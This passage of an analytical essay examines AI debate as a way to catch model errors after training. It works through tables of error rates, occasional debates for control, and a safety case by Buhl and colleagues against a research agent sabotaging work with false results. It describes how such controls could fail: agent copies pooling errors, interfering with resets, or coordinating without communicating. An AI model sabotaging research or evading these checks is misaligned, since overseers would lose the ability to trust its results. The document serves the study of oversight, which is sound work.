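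However, if training has worked, the example overstates how much the opponent helps. Refutable errors lose debates, so training should have removed most of them. Once training is complete, a model that could have given the true answer gives a false one only if the false one loses fewer debates. We therefore can't expect another debate with the same opponent and judge to expose it.

Suppose training had replaced 54 of the 60 refutable errors with true answers:

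| | 60 refutable errors left | 6 refutable errors left |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 900 | 954 |
| False answers that are hard to refute | 40 | 40 |
| Answers the opponent flags | 140 | 102 |
| False answers among those | 50 | 7 |
| False answers that pass | 50 | 39 |
| Error rate with no opponent | 10% | 4.6% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In the right-hand column, the opponent flags 95 true answers while catching seven false ones, and the answers it doesn't flag are barely more reliable than the whole set, so the user loses very little without it. The 40 hard errors appear in both columns, with or without an opponent. These errors are the real gap between defensible and true answers, and that gap arose during training.

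But training can remove a refutable error only if the model has a better answer to give. If it can't solve a problem, it will give some wrong answer however often such answers lose. The flawed solution to the cubic equation comes from 65% of the way through a training run, well after accuracy had levelled off, and the second debater still refuted it. Real models probably fall somewhere between the two columns. The same opponent would still catch errors that come from lack of ability, but would rarely catch errors that training had favoured because they win.

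An opponent that ran on every answer would also catch new errors. Suppose users ask the model in the right-hand column about a subject that its training didn't cover, and its refutable errors rise from 6 back to 60 per 1,000 answers. The opponent would flag most of the new errors.

Occasional debates, which Kenton and colleagues suggest for control, would protect users less. The share of answers flagged would rise from 10.2% to 14%, and a developer running debates on a random sample of answers would need several hundred to distinguish that rise from chance. The developer would then know that something had changed and could retrain the model, but users whose answers fell outside the sample would have had no warning.

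### A fresh opponent or a stronger one

The first debater's surviving errors are adapted to one opponent and one judge, so an opponent that played no part in training might notice different errors. If a new opponent caught 30% of the hard errors instead of 5%, and were otherwise the same, it would let through 29 false answers instead of 39 in the right-hand column. The improvement lasts only while the developer keeps the new opponent out of training. If the developer starts rewarding the model for answers that survive this opponent's objections, the remaining errors will become ones that it misses too.

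A developer could get a fresh opponent by using a model from another company, or by giving the old opponent new abilities. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, nobody could run code or use a calculator. An opponent that could run code would have quickly refuted the wrong answer to the secretary problem by listing every possible typing order. An opponent with access to a library could look up the sources that a literature review describes.

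Time to think also matters. Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' private reasoning to save money. Its critics would often announce a flaw, realise that it wasn't one, and go through several more false ones before finding a real mistake, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. A user reading such a critique would probably distrust it too.

It is less clear how much a stronger opponent would add. Arcadia Alignment found almost no benefit from optimising the critic, but it measured which solutions won. It did not test how many errors a better critic could still find in a model trained against a weaker one. Obfuscated arguments limit the possible gain, and a stronger opponent may also get better at attacking true answers. A developer with a stronger, trustworthy model could ask it the question directly, but an untrusted one is still useful as a critic if someone can check its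 objections.

### Debating and retraining throughout use

Buhl and colleagues work out the most detailed plan for keeping the opponent. Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The argument has four main claims:

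1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction will not grow past a set limit during use, because training continues.
4. At that error rate, the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claims about equilibrium and accuracy concern training. What happens after training depends on the other two.

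The setting is deliberately restrictive. One copy of the model discusses research ideas with the staff but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person roughly one to two weeks. It runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. They exclude questions about values, partly because they expect people to make fewer systematic errors on technical questions.

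In this setting, debaters continue to argue about whether each answer is true and whether each action is the right next step. The verdicts become rewards, and the developers update the model after every *k* steps. If the model meets new kinds of questions, or was behaving well only because it was in training, the verdicts start to go against its mistakes and the next updates discourage them.

Developers update the model only after it makes mistakes, so the plan works only where a mistake does little damage. Buhl and colleagues use Christiano's notion of a low-stakes setting, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. If the worst possible step costs $100 and the developers update the model every 1,000 steps, a model that suddenly went completely wrong could do at most $100,000 of damage before the next update. That loss has to be small compared with what is at stake overall.

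They also give a formula for the total loss over *T* steps, compared with a perfectly aligned system. Leaving out constants, it is

*r* × *k* × √*T* + *r* × *ε* × *T*

where *r* is the most that one step can cost and *ε* is the error rate that remains at equilibrium. The left-hand term is the cost of drifting and being corrected. It grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the cost per step keeps falling. The right-hand term is the cost of errors that debate doesn't remove, and it grows in step with use. With *r* = 1, *k* = 10 and *ε* = 1%, each term comes to 10,000 after a million steps. After 100 million steps, the left-hand term is 100,000 and the right-hand one is a million. Continued debate can deal with new errors this way, but the errors that survived training keep adding up.

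The finished paper gets a stricter check because the company will act on it. The developers train a "checker" version of the model on questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The checker then debates the paper *n* times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

Repetition helps only under certain conditions. Apply the numbers from the left-hand column of the table to 1,000 papers, and suppose that the debates are independent and any objection sinks a paper:

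| Debates a paper must pass | True papers that pass | False papers that pass | Share of passing papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 729 | 39 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 531 | 31 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 314 | 24 | 7.1% |

The second debate removes most of the remaining refutable errors. Further debates make things worse, because the opponent objects to true papers (10%) more often than to false ones that are hard to refute (5%). Repeated debates would work very well if spurious objections made a true paper fail only once in 1,000 debates, since 60 debates would then pass 94% of the true papers and fewer than 5% of the hard false ones. So developers need to know how often true papers fail before relying on repeated debates. The debates are also unlikely to be fully independent, since the same opponent will tend to raise the same objections to the same paper.

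These debates would miss some problems no matter how many were run. A paper can mislead or frame its question badly even if every statement in it is true. Buhl and colleagues hope that debating each action the agent takes while preparing the paper will catch some of these problems, and they say developers may need other methods for harm that builds up from individually innocent choices.

For the claim about harm, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. Suppose a 12-hour run takes 5,000 steps and at most 1% of them are wrong. The agent gets at most 50 bad steps per run, so if faking a convincing result takes several hundred, the agent can't do it. But the 1% is an average, and the argument fails if copies of the agent can pool their errors. Over 100 runs, 1% comes to 5,000 bad steps, enough to make every step of one run bad. The resets are meant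 to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues note that they could fail if the agent interferes with them, or if the copies coordinate without communicating because they think alike. The agent might also become more capable through the continued training, and so need fewer bad steps.

They don't think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques, and it isn't meant for settings where a single bad action could be a disaster, because an update would come too late. One of their ideas is to have the model propose many candidate actions and debate them before it takes any. The opponent's objection could then still change what happens.
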